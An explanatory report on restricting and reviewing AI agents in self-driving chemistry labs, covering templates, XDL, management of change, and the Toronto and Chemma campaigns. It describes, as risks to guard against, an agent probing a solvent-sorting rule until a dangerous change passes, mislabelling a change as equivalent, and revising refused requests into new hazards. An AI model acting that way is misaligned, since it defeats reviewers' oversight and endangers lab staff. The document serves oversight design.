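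### One amide coupling under each restriction

To join benzoic acid to benzylamine using the reagent CDI, a chemist might dissolve the acid in tetrahydrofuran in a small vented vial at room temperature, add the CDI, wait until carbon dioxide stops coming off, and then add the amine. The wait matters because CDI also reacts with amines, so adding everything at the start could turn some of the benzylamine into a urea.

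| Decision | Class: amide coupling | Template: acid + amine → amide | Validated procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting materials | Any that give an amide | Any acid and amine that fit the pattern | Benzoic acid and benzylamine |
| Coupling reagent | Free | Free | CDI |
| Solvent | Free | Free | Tetrahydrofuran |
| Order of addition | Free | Free | Acid, CDI, a wait, then the amine |
| Temperature | Free | Free | Room temperature |
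| Scale and vessel | Free | Free | The amount and vented vial that the chemist tested |

The class and the template differ only in the first row. Many chemists would call the reaction of an acid chloride with an amine an amide coupling, but the acid chloride doesn't fit this template because it has a chlorine atom where the acid has a hydroxyl group. Under either restriction, an agent could replace CDI with DIC and Oxyma, which can react together to form hydrogen cyanide.

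### Writing a template and matching it

*Predictive chemistry* (2022), a review of machine learning for reactions, describes a template as a crude "rule of chemistry". Experts can write templates by hand, or software can extract them from recorded reactions in four steps:

1. The software maps the atoms, which means matching each atom in the product to the same atom in the starting materials.
2. It compares each atom before and after the reaction and keeps those whose neighbours, charge or number of hydrogens have changed. In the amide coupling, the acid's carbon loses an oxygen and gains a nitrogen, and the nitrogen loses a hydrogen.
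3. It adds some of the surrounding atoms, often those directly attached to the ones that changed.
4. It writes the result in SMARTS, a notation for pieces of molecules.

A simple template for the coupling looks like this:

`[C:1](=[O:2])[OH].[N;H1,H2:3]>>[C:1](=[O:2])[N:3]`

The left side describes a carbon with a double-bonded oxygen and a hydroxyl group, followed after the dot by a nitrogen with one or two hydrogens. The right side shows the carbon bonded to the nitrogen. The numbers after the colons match atoms on the left to atoms on the right. Templates can include further conditions, such as X3 in *Automated reaction database and reaction network analysis* (2018), which means that an atom has three neighbours.

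To use the template, software searches new molecules for the patterns on the left. If it finds both, it changes the bonds and writes out the product. Benzoic acid and benzylamine match, for example. But the nitrogen pattern also matches an amide with a hydrogen on its nitrogen, which would hardly react under the same conditions, so a chemist still has to judge whether molecules that match will react.

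The more surrounding atoms a template includes, the fewer reactions it matches. Without the double-bonded oxygen, the acid pattern above would match ordinary alcohols too. With too many surrounding atoms, a template may match little except the reaction it came from. According to *Precise atom-to-atom mapping for organic reactions via human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2024), a popular extraction program produced one template for every four reactions in a standard set of patent reactions, while a more general method produced one for every 76. At those rates, 50,000 reactions would yield about 12,500 templates with the first method and 660 with the second. *Prediction of Compound Synthesis Accessibility Based on Reaction Knowledge Graph* (2022) describes an extraction that produced 7,466,854 templates, far more than anyone could review for safety.

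*AutoTemplate* (2024) therefore keeps only the essential atom and bond types. That suits its purpose of repairing reaction data, but a safety reviewer might need the details it leaves out, since the surrounding atoms could include an unstable group. According to the atom-mapping paper, many reaction records also omit essential reagents and catalysts, so software can't extract them.

### Assigning a reaction to a class

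*Rxn-INSIGHT* (2024) describes a program that names and classifies reactions using bond-electron matrices, tables that record which atoms share bonds. If B is the table for the starting materials and E is the table for the products, the change is:

R = E − B

For the amide coupling, with water written as the by-product, R contains −1 for the carbon–oxygen and nitrogen–hydrogen bonds that break, +1 for the carbon–nitrogen and oxygen–hydrogen bonds that form, and zero everywhere else. Classification software compares changes like these with a library of known patterns and assigns the name or class of the matching pattern. If the record lists only the acid, the amine and the amide, the software gives the same result whether the chemist used CDI or DIC with Oxyma.

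Programs also differ in how they relate reaction names to classes. In NameRXN, every name belongs to one class, so reactions with the same name always have the same class. *Rxn-INSIGHT* assigns names and classes separately, so reactions with the same name can have different classes. A laboratory that approves a class therefore has to specify which program it uses to classify reactions and whether approval depends on the name or the class.

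A single reaction name can cover reagents with quite different hazards. NameRXN has one name for "methylation", the addition of a methyl group. In a test on 50,000 patent reactions, *Rxn-INSIGHT* recognized 86.8% of the methylations using 15 patterns. The patterns differed in which atom received the methyl group or in which reagent supplied it, such as methyl iodide or dimethyl sulphate, which are both toxic. Approving "methylation" might also allow the use of diazomethane, a toxic gas that can explode, which chemists can use to methylate acids.

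### Choosing among matched templates

*LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes MolReAct, an agent that works within a fixed set of templates. MolReAct starts with a molecule and looks for reactions that would improve its properties, such as how strongly it binds to a protein. Other programs predicted these properties, and nobody made the molecules it designed in a laboratory.

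At each step, software compares the current molecule with 115 templates and keeps those that match. A language model studies the molecule with tools that report its functional groups, rings and reactive sites. It then picks promising templates and names another starting material where one is needed. Software rejects a proposal if that material is missing from the catalogue of Enamine, a chemical supplier, or if applying the template doesn't produce a valid molecule. The remaining choices form the action space:

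A(s) = { a : Catalog(a) and Valid(a) } ∪ { stop }

Here s is the current molecule and a is a reaction the language model proposed for it. The model can propose up to ten reactions, and a smaller model either chooses one of those that remain or stops. The product then becomes the new s, and this can repeat for up to five reactions.

The action space is dynamic because the choices depend on the molecule, but the 115 templates are fixed. MolReAct can therefore reach molecules that nobody had considered, but the software limits it to reaction types that people had approved. In tests on four proteins, 66% to 76% of the different starting materials that the model proposed were in the catalogue, and the catalogue check rejected the rest.

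However, the catalogue shows only that a chemical is for sale. Li, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the templates do not model reaction conditions and that the routes need experimental testing. One of their example routes attaches a cyanide group to a ring, and another turns a cyanide group into a tetrazole, a ring containing four nitrogen atoms. Chemists commonly use a cyanide salt for the first reaction and an azide for the second. Anyone making these molecules would have to choose the salt, solvent and temperature, and much of the danger depends on those choices.

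### XDL and reaction blueprints

A validated procedure needs a more complete notation than a template does. The Chemputer, a modular synthesis robot developed at the University of Glasgow, uses the Chemical Description Language (XDL). An XDL file lists the reagents and equipment and gives the steps, such as adding, heating or separating, in order. Because the language isn't tied to one machine, different robots can run the same procedure.

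XDL does not limit which reactions a robot can run. *Chemputer and chemputation* (Cronin, Pagel and Sharma, 2026) describes a general-purpose arrangement of the hardware as "not process or chemical reaction limited". Amide coupling is perhaps the small-molecule reaction that chemists have programmed most often, according to the paper, but XDL could describe a dangerous reaction just as precisely. To restrict an agent, a laboratory has to approve particular XDL files and block the rest.

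Šiaučiulis, Knittl-Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis*, added reaction blueprints, which work like functions in programming. A blueprint fixes the sequence of steps and the relative amounts. The user supplies the reagents and the scale, and can change default settings such as the reaction time. Software then calculates the masses and volumes. The team used a sequence of blueprints to make three related catalysts, in batches of 2.1 to 3.5 g. Each sequence ran for 34 to 38 hours without interruption.

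One step removed a Boc group with trifluoroacetic acid. This worked for the first catalyst, but with the other two it either gave a side product or decomposed the material. The team switched to hydrogen chloride by changing a single input. They later found that a different work-up helped, and they gave each acid its own blueprint.

The change solved the problem, which shows why chemists want flexible blueprints. It also shows that a procedure that works for one molecule can fail on a close relative. If an agent can put any acid into a blueprint, the laboratory has approved much more than the recipe it tested. The same is true if the agent can set the scale, because changing that one input can make every volume ten times larger, and the larger batch will lose heat less easily.

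### Checking procedures from the literature

Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026), in *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, used language models to turn published procedures into XDL. Their system checks each translation in three ways:

- A parser looks for errors in the code, unclear units, and missing equipment or reagents.
- A language model compares the XDL with the original text and looks for missing or misplaced steps.
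- A simulation runs the steps within the limits of a particular robot and catches settings such as a temperature or stirring speed outside the permitted range.

Any errors go back to the model that wrote the XDL, for up to six rounds. In a test on 150 procedures, 149 became valid XDL and 142 passed all the checks. Pagel and colleagues say the checks help confirm that a robot can run a procedure but don't guarantee that the translation is complete or accurate.

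None of the checks is designed to find chemical hazards such as incompatible reagents, thermal runaway or gas release. They could still prevent some accidents, for example by restoring a cooling step that the first model left out. But if the original procedure calls for mixing sodium hydride with DMF, a faithful translation will include that step and can pass every check.

The team removed some of the system's reference data to test how much the data helped. In one example, the system then approved a procedure that set too high a temperature for boiling a methanol solution under reflux, where a condenser returns the vapour to the flask as liquid.

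The system also changed some procedures. A German text told the chemist to lift the flask halfway out of its heating bath, which the robot couldn't do, so the system lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C. In another procedure, it treated an instruction to extract a product 30 times as an error and changed the number to three. It also turned "dropwise" into an addition lasting ten minutes. Pagel and colleagues consider such estimates reasonable in most cases. But dropwise addition is often a safety measure in which the chemist watches the temperature and slows down if the mixture gets too warm, and an addition fixed at ten minutes omits that check.

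The team ran six syntheses on two kinds of robot, and five gave the intended product. The procedure with the altered number of extractions gave none. A chemist who closely followed the published version couldn't make it work either, so the change probably didn't cause the failure. The procedure had passed the software checks even though the reaction didn't work.

The system can store a procedure as "validated" without anyone having physically run it. A laboratory that used such a database as its approved list would need to know which entries someone had run and whether anyone had measured the heat and gas released.

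### Hard cases for an approved reaction

A reaction in an approved class can become dangerous when the solvent changes. One of MolReAct's example routes uses N-alkylation, which replaces a hydrogen on a nitrogen atom with a carbon group. Chemists sometimes use sodium hydride as the base for this reaction. If an agent replaced the solvent tetrahydrofuran with DMF, the sodium hydride and DMF would form one of the best-known dangerous mixtures in organic synthesis. The reaction's class and template would stay the same, so the approval has to cover the base and solvent together.

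A second reactive group in the starting material can also cause problems. If the agent replaces benzoic acid with a molecule that has both an acid and an amine, the new molecule matches the template but can also react with itself and form chains. When a template can act at several places in a molecule, MolReAct keeps the first valid product it generates, so that the same choice always gives the same result. In a real vial, the possible reactions would compete. Software could count the matches and send any molecule with more than one match to a chemist.

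Counting matches would miss an unstable group that takes no part in the intended reaction. Benzoic acid with an azide group attached fits the amide template as well as plain benzoic acid, but the azide may decompose if the mixture gets too hot. Whoever writes the template can exclude azides, peroxides and other groups with known dangers. A procedure needs these exclusions if it accepts any acid rather than a fixed starting material.

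Two approved steps may also be unsafe when run in the same vessel. Suppose the first uses five chemicals and the second uses four different ones. Reviewers who assessed the steps separately would have covered 10 pairs of chemicals in the first and 6 in the second. Running the second step in the mixture left by the first makes another 5 × 4 = 20 pairs possible, not counting products and by-products.

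Robots already run sequences like this. Šiaučiulis and colleagues programmed the Chemputer to carry out an epoxidation (an oxidation) and then a reduction in the same mixture, so any leftover oxidant could come into contact with the reducing agent. The team was following published reactions, so chemists had experience with the combination. An agent that joined two separately approved blueprints might have no such experience to draw on. The laboratory could require a work-up between them to remove leftover reagents, or it could approve the whole sequence as one procedure.

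Software can also assign a reaction to the wrong class. Classification often depends on atom mapping, and *Reactivities of N-Nitrosamines against Common Reagents and Reaction Conditions* (2024) cites a reported accuracy of 76% for one mapping program on a curated set of reactions. Other programs may do better, and a mapping error doesn't always change the class. Mistakes in the reaction records also cause problems. The study that extracted more than seven million templates found reactions with a solvent, such as methanol, listed as a starting material.

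Even perfect classification software can only classify the reaction an agent plans. Chemists can use DPPA, a reagent containing an azide group, to couple an acid with an amine. When heated, the same mixture can instead undergo a Curtius rearrangement, which releases nitrogen and can lead to a urea. If an agent described the experiment as an amide coupling, the software would classify it as one, but the vial could still fill with gas if the temperature was too high.

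### Hazards that each restriction removes

The table assumes that the laboratory's software enforces the restriction and that the robot follows the approved procedure.

| Hazard | Class | Template | Validated procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas or unstable intermediates from an unapproved reaction type | Mostly removed, if the software identifies the type correctly | Mostly removed, with the same condition | Removed |
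| An unstable group in the starting material | Remains | Removed only if the template excludes the group | Removed if the procedure fixes the starting material |
| A dangerous combination of solvent and reagent | Remains | Remains | Removed if the assessment covered it |
| Build-up of unreacted material from adding things too fast or in the wrong order | Remains | Remains | Removed if the procedure also fixes the rate |
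| Overheating on a larger scale | Remains | Remains | Removed up to the scale that someone assessed |
| Contact with leftovers from another step | Remains | Remains | Removed if the procedure covers the whole sequence |
| Failed cooling or a mislabelled bottle | Remains | Remains | Remains, though the assessment may have planned for it |

Restricting reaction types can block hazardous combinations that a list of permitted chemicals would allow. For example, a laboratory might permit an aromatic amine for amide couplings and sodium nitrite for some other purpose. In acid, the two can form a potentially explosive diazonium salt. A rule that permitted only amide and Suzuki couplings would block this step even if every ingredient were on the list, provided that the agent declared the step or the software recognized it.

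A template is more useful for checking the starting materials because software can search the whole molecule for groups the reviewer wants to exclude. Neither restriction is enough on its own for an agent that also chooses the solvent and reagents and can start the robot.

A validated procedure removes the most hazards, but it also limits discovery the most if every detail stays fixed. Blueprints are a compromise if the laboratory limits their inputs. For the CDI coupling, a chemist could approve 20 acids, a maximum amount and a narrow temperature range, while keeping the solvent, order of addition and vented vial fixed. The agent could then try the approved acids without supervision, but the software would stop it from changing the solvent.

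## Reviewing the changes an agent makes

When software stops an agent from changing a solvent, someone has to decide whether to allow the change. Chemical plants face the same decision whenever an engineer wants to alter a running process. They use a procedure called management of change, in which people review and authorize a change before anyone makes it. The industry learned the need for this from accidents, the best known of which involved no new chemical.

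### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

In 1974 the Nypro works at Flixborough, in eastern England, made an ingredient of nylon by blowing air through hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in six large reactors connected in a row. In March, staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed it and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. The pipe had bends because the two reactors stood at different heights, and it had flexible bellows at each end. The designers sketched it in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody calculated how the pressure inside would push on the bends. The works engineer, who might have asked for this calculation, had left earlier that year, and the company had not replaced him.

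With the pipe in place, the plant ran the same reaction with the same chemicals as before. After two months, on 1 June, the pipe gave way, and the escaping cyclohexane exploded and killed 28 people. Engineers still disagree about exactly what broke the pipe, but nobody disputes that the company installed it without a proper design.

### What the American rule requires

In the United States, OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) set out how companies must manage processes that could cause a major chemical accident. The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before any such change, the employer has to address:

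- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- what has to change in the operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorize it

A reviewer working through this list at Flixborough would have had to ask for the missing calculation.

The employer must also inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including maintenance staff and contractors, before the process restarts. If the change makes the recorded safety information or operating procedures out of date, the employer must update them.

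The rule exempts a replacement in kind, which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A new pump of the same model usually qualifies, as does a drum of solvent that meets the same written standard as the last one. A replacement doesn't qualify just because it does the same job. The temporary pipe at Flixborough carried the same liquid as the original connections, but it was narrower and had a different shape.

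Staff changes can also need a review. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when they do. The closest equivalent in an automated laboratory is a new version of the language model, because a different model then chooses the experiments for the same chemicals and robot.

### Why most laboratories are outside the rule

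The rule applies to processes that involve a listed chemical above a threshold quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. That weight is nearly 1,300 four-litre bottles of tetrahydrofuran, far more than most research laboratories ever hold. A separate OSHA rule for laboratories requires a written plan listing the operations that need advance approval, but it largely lets the employer choose them.

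The thresholds make sense for a rule about catastrophes, but the reason for reviewing changes doesn't depend on quantity. A review checks whether an earlier assessment still applies. The same question arises for a vial as for a reactor, although a wrong answer usually does less damage with a vial.

The idea that changes are exceptions doesn't carry over so easily. A plant may run one process for years, while a campaign changes something in every experiment. Stuart describes laboratory risk assessment as a challenge partly because the work is often novel. A laboratory that reviewed every difference from the previous experiment would spend most of its time on reviews.

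### What counts as a change

A workable definition of a change is any difference between the experiment an agent proposes and those described in the hazard assessment. This includes differences in the grade of each chemical, the amounts, the order and speed of addition, the temperature, the vessel, the work-up and the waste, as well as in the limits placed on the agent.

Reviewers have to compare each new experiment with the safety assessment, not with the last experiment. An agent that raises the temperature by 5 °C each round never makes a large change, but after ten rounds the mixture is 50 °C hotter.

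Software can then sort each change. A replacement in kind goes ahead, and so does a change within a range that somebody has already approved. Anything else stops for review.

| Proposed change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new bottle of tetrahydrofuran of the same grade, with the same stabilizer | Replacement in kind | It meets the written specification |
| A new vial with the same part number | Replacement in kind | Its pressure rating and headspace are the same |
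| 70 °C instead of 60 °C, when the assessment covers 40 to 80 °C | Pre-approved range | A chemist has assessed the whole range |
| A different acid from a list of 20 approved for this procedure | Pre-approved range | A chemist has checked each acid with the other ingredients |
| Tetrahydrofuran without the stabilizer | Review | Peroxides can build up faster |
| A permitted solvent with a base that nobody has assessed it with | Review | The permitted list covers each chemical only by itself |
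| The same ingredients, all added at the start | Review | More unreacted material can accumulate |
| Ten times as much material in the same vial | Review | It can release more heat and gas, with less room for the gas |
| A new version of the language model | Review of the agent's permissions | It may propose different experiments or use its tools differently |

The exemption for replacement in kind works only if the record specifies a chemical's grade as well as its name. An agent might also describe 2-methyltetrahydrofuran as equivalent to the recorded solvent, which is often fair with respect to yield, but it is still a different solvent. The software should therefore classify changes by comparing the robot's instructions with the record, and ignore the agent's label for the change.

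The American rule's counterpart to pre-approved ranges is a requirement that companies record safe upper and lower limits for things such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and evaluate what would happen outside them. For an agent, a chemist also has to consider combinations of these limits. Five settings, each with a minimum and a maximum, give 2⁵ = 32 extreme cases, and the worst one isn't always the hottest. In a slow reaction, the lowest temperature may let the most unreacted reagent accumulate.

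### One solvent swap, from request to restart

Suppose an agent is running Suzuki couplings at 80 °C in dioxane, with potassium carbonate as the base. The yield is stuck at 20% because the starting material hardly dissolves, so the agent proposes switching to dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO). DMSO is on the permitted list because another project uses it, but no assessment covers its use in this reaction. The software therefore holds the experiment and sends it to a chemist. In the meantime, the agent can keep running experiments in dioxane.

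The chemist first checks the technical reason for the requested change. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* argues that agents must explain why they propose an experiment, and describes systems that record which agent proposed a molecule and why. Here the agent's reason is solubility. The chemist asks whether a little more water, which the approved range allows, would have the same effect. The log shows that the agent already tried this without success, so the request is reasonable.

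She begins the safety check by looking for hazardous pairs of chemicals. Searching CAS's free Chemical Safety Library takes a minute, but finding nothing there wouldn't show that the mixture is safe. Published thermal screening found that DMSO with potassium carbonate decomposes far above 80 °C, but those tests did not include her palladium catalyst or her halide. She accepts this evidence as enough for half a gram in a vial and notes that a larger batch would need its own test. DMSO also passes easily through skin and can carry dissolved chemicals with it, so she checks which gloves the technician uses.

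Then she reads the rest of the agent's plan. After the coupling, the agent intends to remove a Boc group with strong acid in the same vial. The carbon dioxide was already a reason to use a vented vial, and mixing strong acid with DMSO is a separate known hazard. She approves the coupling but forbids the acid step until the DMSO is gone. A reviewer who saw only the reagents for the coupling would have missed the danger of adding acid afterward.

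The change also affects the operating procedure. The robot will wash the DMSO out with water instead of evaporating it, and the heater will have a cut-out that the agent can't adjust. The waste needs its own bottle, because the shared one may contain acid chlorides, which can react violently with DMSO.

She sets the approval to lapse after 12 experiments or on Friday, whichever comes first. The laboratory's rules name her as the person who can authorize a new solvent, and the agent cannot approve its own request. Before the first run, she tells the night technician and the person who collects the waste about the new solvent. Her record covers this solvent with this base and these halides, up to a stated temperature and amount. The software can then treat the remaining experiments within those limits as pre-approved.

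### Two hundred changes a day

A review like that could easily take half an hour. If an agent proposed 200 changes a day and a person reviewed each one:

200 × 30 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

The laboratory would need 12 or 13 people who did nothing else. Two hundred is high but not absurd, since two standard 96-well plates hold 192 reactions.

Half an hour may be too pessimistic. Müller and colleagues, who developed La Agente Óptima, cite a catalysis campaign in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or 13 minutes each. The agent in the same study needed about one hour and worked at twice the experimental throughput. Those people were planning experiments, not reviewing hazards, but reviewing 200 changes at their pace would still take 43 hours. At five minutes each, the most that participants in the workshop Stuart describes would accept, the reviews would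 take almost 17 hours.

Bran and colleagues wrote that operators and expert chemists heavily review any automated chemical platform. That is plausible for a handful of syntheses. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* cites researchers who warn that human evaluation alone doesn't scale, and they are right, because each additional synthesis takes more of the reviewers' time.

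Sorting reduces the work considerably. If N is the number of changes a day, r the share that goes to review and t the time for each, the load is:

H = N × r × t

Suppose that 20 of the 200 changes are replacements in kind, 170 fall inside a pre-approved range and 10 need review. Then r is 0.05 and the review load is 5 hours. A chemist who has only four hours a day for review could handle eight changes, or 4%. One longer review can cover several requests that involve the same new solvent.

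Reviewers should spend some of the saved time checking a sample of the changes the software let through. In the catalysis campaign that Müller and colleagues cite, the language model made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. Checking ten of the 190 unreviewed changes for five minutes each would take 50 minutes.

### A sorting rule that passes the wrong changes

The saving depends on the rule being right. Suppose a laboratory tries to keep the pressure low by letting an agent swap in any permitted solvent that boils at least 50 °C above the reaction temperature. If the campaign uses sodium hydride in tetrahydrofuran at 40 °C, the agent could switch to DMF, which boils at about 153 °C, without a chemist seeing the request. Sodium hydride in DMF can begin to heat itself at about 40 °C.

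Software also makes the same mistake every time. If DMF raises the yield, the agent will probably use it again, perhaps 30 times before morning. A tired reviewer who noticed the danger only half the time would have a 97% chance of catching it within five requests:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

This assumes that the reviewer looks afresh each time, which is optimistic because people tend to approve what they have approved before. Even so, the reviewer has more than one chance to notice a problem.

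A rule for replacement in kind can fail in a similar way. Sodium borohydride powder and pellets have the same name and registry number, and possibly the same purity, but the powder can release hydrogen much faster. If the specification leaves out physical form, swapping pellets for powder would count as a replacement in kind.

An agent may also find gaps in a rule without looking for them. If the software refuses one solvent, the agent can propose others until one passes. The solvents that pass will include some that the rule wrongly allows. After repeated refusals, a person should therefore review the agent's latest proposal, even if it passes.

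Any change the software doesn't recognize should stop for review, because reviewing a harmless change wastes half an hour, while passing a dangerous one could injure somebody. Before the campaign, chemists can also test the rule on changes they know to be dangerous, such as adding dichloromethane to the work-up of an azide reaction. If the rule passes any of them, they need to correct it before the robot starts.

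### An unwritten limit at Texas Tech

Software can enforce only written limits, and laboratories often leave important limits unwritten. In January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University was breaking up clumps of an explosive metal compound when it detonated. He lost three fingers and injured an eye.

The injured student's supervisors had intended to limit how much of the compound anyone made at a time. They passed the limit on by word of mouth, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no system for making sure that students knew it or followed it. The student and a colleague had made about a hundred times the limit.

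They wanted one batch large enough for all their tests because small batches might differ from one another. They had also found that small amounts did not go off on impact when wet, and they assumed that larger amounts would not either. A change review would have given somebody a chance to question both the larger batch and the assumption.

An agent could easily make the same argument for a larger batch, since consistent samples make better data. If only a supervisor knows the limit on batch size, the agent has no access to it. Stating the limit in the prompt is better, and enforcing it in the software that dispenses the chemicals is better still. The limit should also apply to the total amount present. Otherwise an agent could stay below it in each of 100 runs and then combine the products in one vial.

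T2 Laboratories, which altered its recipe in batch after batch, shows that companies can also let changes through without review.

### The Toronto oxidant screen

The Toronto campaign that tested oxidants for making a dye had written limits and software that enforced them. The agent, which Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues built on Claude Opus 5, proposed six oxidant systems from the laboratory's stock, at four strengths each, plus four control wells. After chemists reviewed the design, people pipetted the 28 mixtures by hand, left them to react for 16 hours and stopped the reactions.

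After that, the agent controlled the measurements. It drafted limits covering the objective, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the wells it could use. An injection puts a tiny sample from one well into the instrument. A researcher had to approve these limits once and separately switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent could then choose wells, submit them and interpret the results without asking each time. At one point it worked under that single approval for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

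The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason for the refusal | Number |
|---|---|
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's permission to act | 1 |

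The software refused 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, or less than 3%, but most of the calls were not attempts to run anything. Ten of the refusals were of requests to measure a well. The agent successfully submitted 31 such requests before and during the campaign, so the software refused about a quarter of its measurement requests. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, which suggests that the agent was adjusting to the system rather than repeatedly testing its limits.

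When the software refused the injection because the agent lacked permission, the agent posted the request in the shared workspace for the researcher. That is how an agent should respond to a change that needs review. Its instructions also told it to use a refusal to correct its next attempt. This works well when the instrument is busy, but if a request is refused for chemical reasons, an agent that revises it until it is accepted could introduce a different hazard.

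About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. Nobody was in danger, because each injection was a fraction of a microlitre from a finished reaction, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But if the same record had held a temperature limit, somebody could have raised it in the same way. Liu and colleagues report the bypass as a limitation of their system.

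The size of a limit can also affect how an agent behaves before reaching it. In later simulations with the recorded data, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection under a smaller limit. When the limit allowed enough injections to cover the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at its 21st. Liu and colleagues ran the larger limit only once, so this result may not be typical, but it is a reason to review a higher limit even if the change looks purely administrative.

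None of the 12 refusals concerned a chemical hazard. Liu and colleagues say that their checks control which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether a proposed experiment is dangerous. They did not test the emergency stop during the physical campaign, or a campaign that pauses on a warning sign and waits for a person to decide. Reviewing changes during a chemical campaign would require such a pause. The screen is good evidence that software can hold an agent to approved limits on measurements, but it provides little evidence about whether the same arrangement would catch a hazardous solvent.

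### A safety agent as reviewer

Liu and colleagues suggest using El Agente Seguro, a safety agent from a June 2026 preprint by Kang, Leong and colleagues, before a person approves a campaign's limits. On the Toronto plate, it might have assessed each oxidant in combination with the amine, and what would happen if someone emptied all the wells into one waste bottle. Liu and colleagues did not connect the two systems.

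Its name indicates that it belongs to a family of agents from Alán Aspuru-Guzik's group at the University of Toronto. In the Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026), Aspuru-Guzik writes that his group is developing El Agente to work directly with self-driving laboratories, to drive discovery and ensure safety. Using El Agente for both is convenient, but if the agent that proposes a solvent and the agent that checks it use the same language model, they may overlook the same hazard. Checking the solvent against a compatibility table or a reaction database would at least produce different errors.

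Checking the limits before a campaign also happens too early to catch a solvent that the agent first proposes in the twentieth round. The laboratory would have to run the safety agent again for every change that needs review. The safety agent could search the databases and draft answers to the questions in the American rule, which might cut the chemist's time from 30 minutes per review to 10. Ten reviews a day would then take the chemist less than two hours.

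The risk is that the chemist would start reading only the draft. In the DMSO example, she found the most important problem by looking at the step after the coupling, and a draft that covered only the coupling would have left it out. The safety agent should therefore receive the whole plan, including the work-up and the waste. It could be allowed to hold an experiment without a person's approval, but only a person should be able to release one.

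## What restriction costs in discovery

Most of the experiments that a permitted list or a reviewer blocks would have been harmless, and a few might have worked better than anything the agent was allowed to run. That loss is hard to measure because the blocked experiments are never run. The most direct evidence comes from a campaign in which a language model could propose ligands from outside the starting set. Tests on conditions that chemists have already measured help show how much of such a success comes from the wider choice.

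### The case for an open search

Let S be a closed set of experiments, T a larger set that contains it, and f(x) the yield of experiment x. Then:

max f(x) over S ≤ max f(x) over T

If the best solvent is missing from the list of allowed solvents, a better optimizer can only find the best remaining one sooner. A poor list can also make a workable reaction look impossible, and the chemist may give up on the molecule.

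A list built from conditions that worked for similar reactions tends to leave out the unusual chemicals that could surprise people.

The discovery of a low-pressure method for making polyethylene began with an ingredient that nobody planning the experiments would have listed. In the early 1950s, Karl Ziegler's group in Germany was using an aluminium compound to join ethylene molecules into chains. One run stopped almost entirely at butene, which is only two ethylenes long, and the group traced this to nickel accidentally left in the pressure vessel. They then tried the aluminium compound with one metal after another and found that titanium gave very long chains at ordinary pressure, whereas manufacturers had been using more than 1,000 atmospheres. Ziegler told the story in his 1963 Nobel lecture.

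Such stories are a biased sample, since chemists have much less reason to retell the unplanned combinations that produced tar or a fire. The second half of Ziegler's discovery also looks a lot like a closed search, because once the group knew that a trace of metal mattered, it could have listed the metals to try.

Chemists can also look for unplanned combinations within a fixed list. *Identifying lead hits in catalyst discovery by screening and deconvoluting complex mixtures* describes a search for new catalysts for a reaction previously reported only with palladium and ruthenium. The team picked four metal compounds and nine ligands from the literature. In this approach, chemists test mixtures of many components and then work out which components of a promising mixture mattered. The 13 components make 78 pairs, few enough for a chemist to check for hazards beforehand. But this kind of search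 can't find a ligand that isn't on the list.

### Chemma's 15 experiments

In *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe training Chemma on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. They distinguish closed reaction spaces from open ones, where chemists choose some starting conditions but don't limit what comes next.

Chemma worked in both closed and open search spaces. When it suggested a ligand outside the fixed list in a closed test, the team asked it again until it suggested one on the list. In the open campaign, chemists could test an unlisted ligand in the lab.

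The open campaign was a Suzuki coupling between 4-bromobiphenyl and a boron compound built on a piperidine ring. According to Zhang and colleagues, nobody had reported an efficient coupling of this kind, although many drugs and natural products contain the structure it makes. Chemists chose the starting base (sodium hydroxide), the first solvent and the additives from experience.

| Round | Ligands | Solvent | Result |
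|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nine: seven from the chemists, two from Chemma | *p*-Xylene, chosen by the chemists | All below 15% yield |
| 1 | Three new ones from Chemma, after retraining on the results of round 0 | 1,4-Dioxane, suggested by the chemists | 67% with the ligand PAd₃ |
| 2 | No new ones | Three others, tried after further exchanges with Chemma | None better than dioxane |

That makes 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 experiments. The 67% is an isolated yield, meaning the chemists purified the product and weighed it. They then used the conditions on four more starting materials, with isolated yields between 45% and 67%.

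This is a success for a model that could name its own ligands. A campaign restricted to the first nine ligands in *p*-xylene would have ended below 15%. However, the ligand and the solvent changed in the same round, so we can't tell how much each contributed. With only 15 runs, the model could not also test PAd₃ in *p*-xylene or the first nine ligands in dioxane, and one of those nine might have worked well in dioxane. Dioxane alone can't explain the result, because the other two new ligands did less well in it than PAd₃.

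Chemma did poorly when it invented ligands. The team made three that nobody had reported and tested them in another reaction. Two gave yields of 6% and 16%, and the third hardly worked. PAd₃, by contrast, was already known and chemists could buy it, so a longer list could easily have included it.

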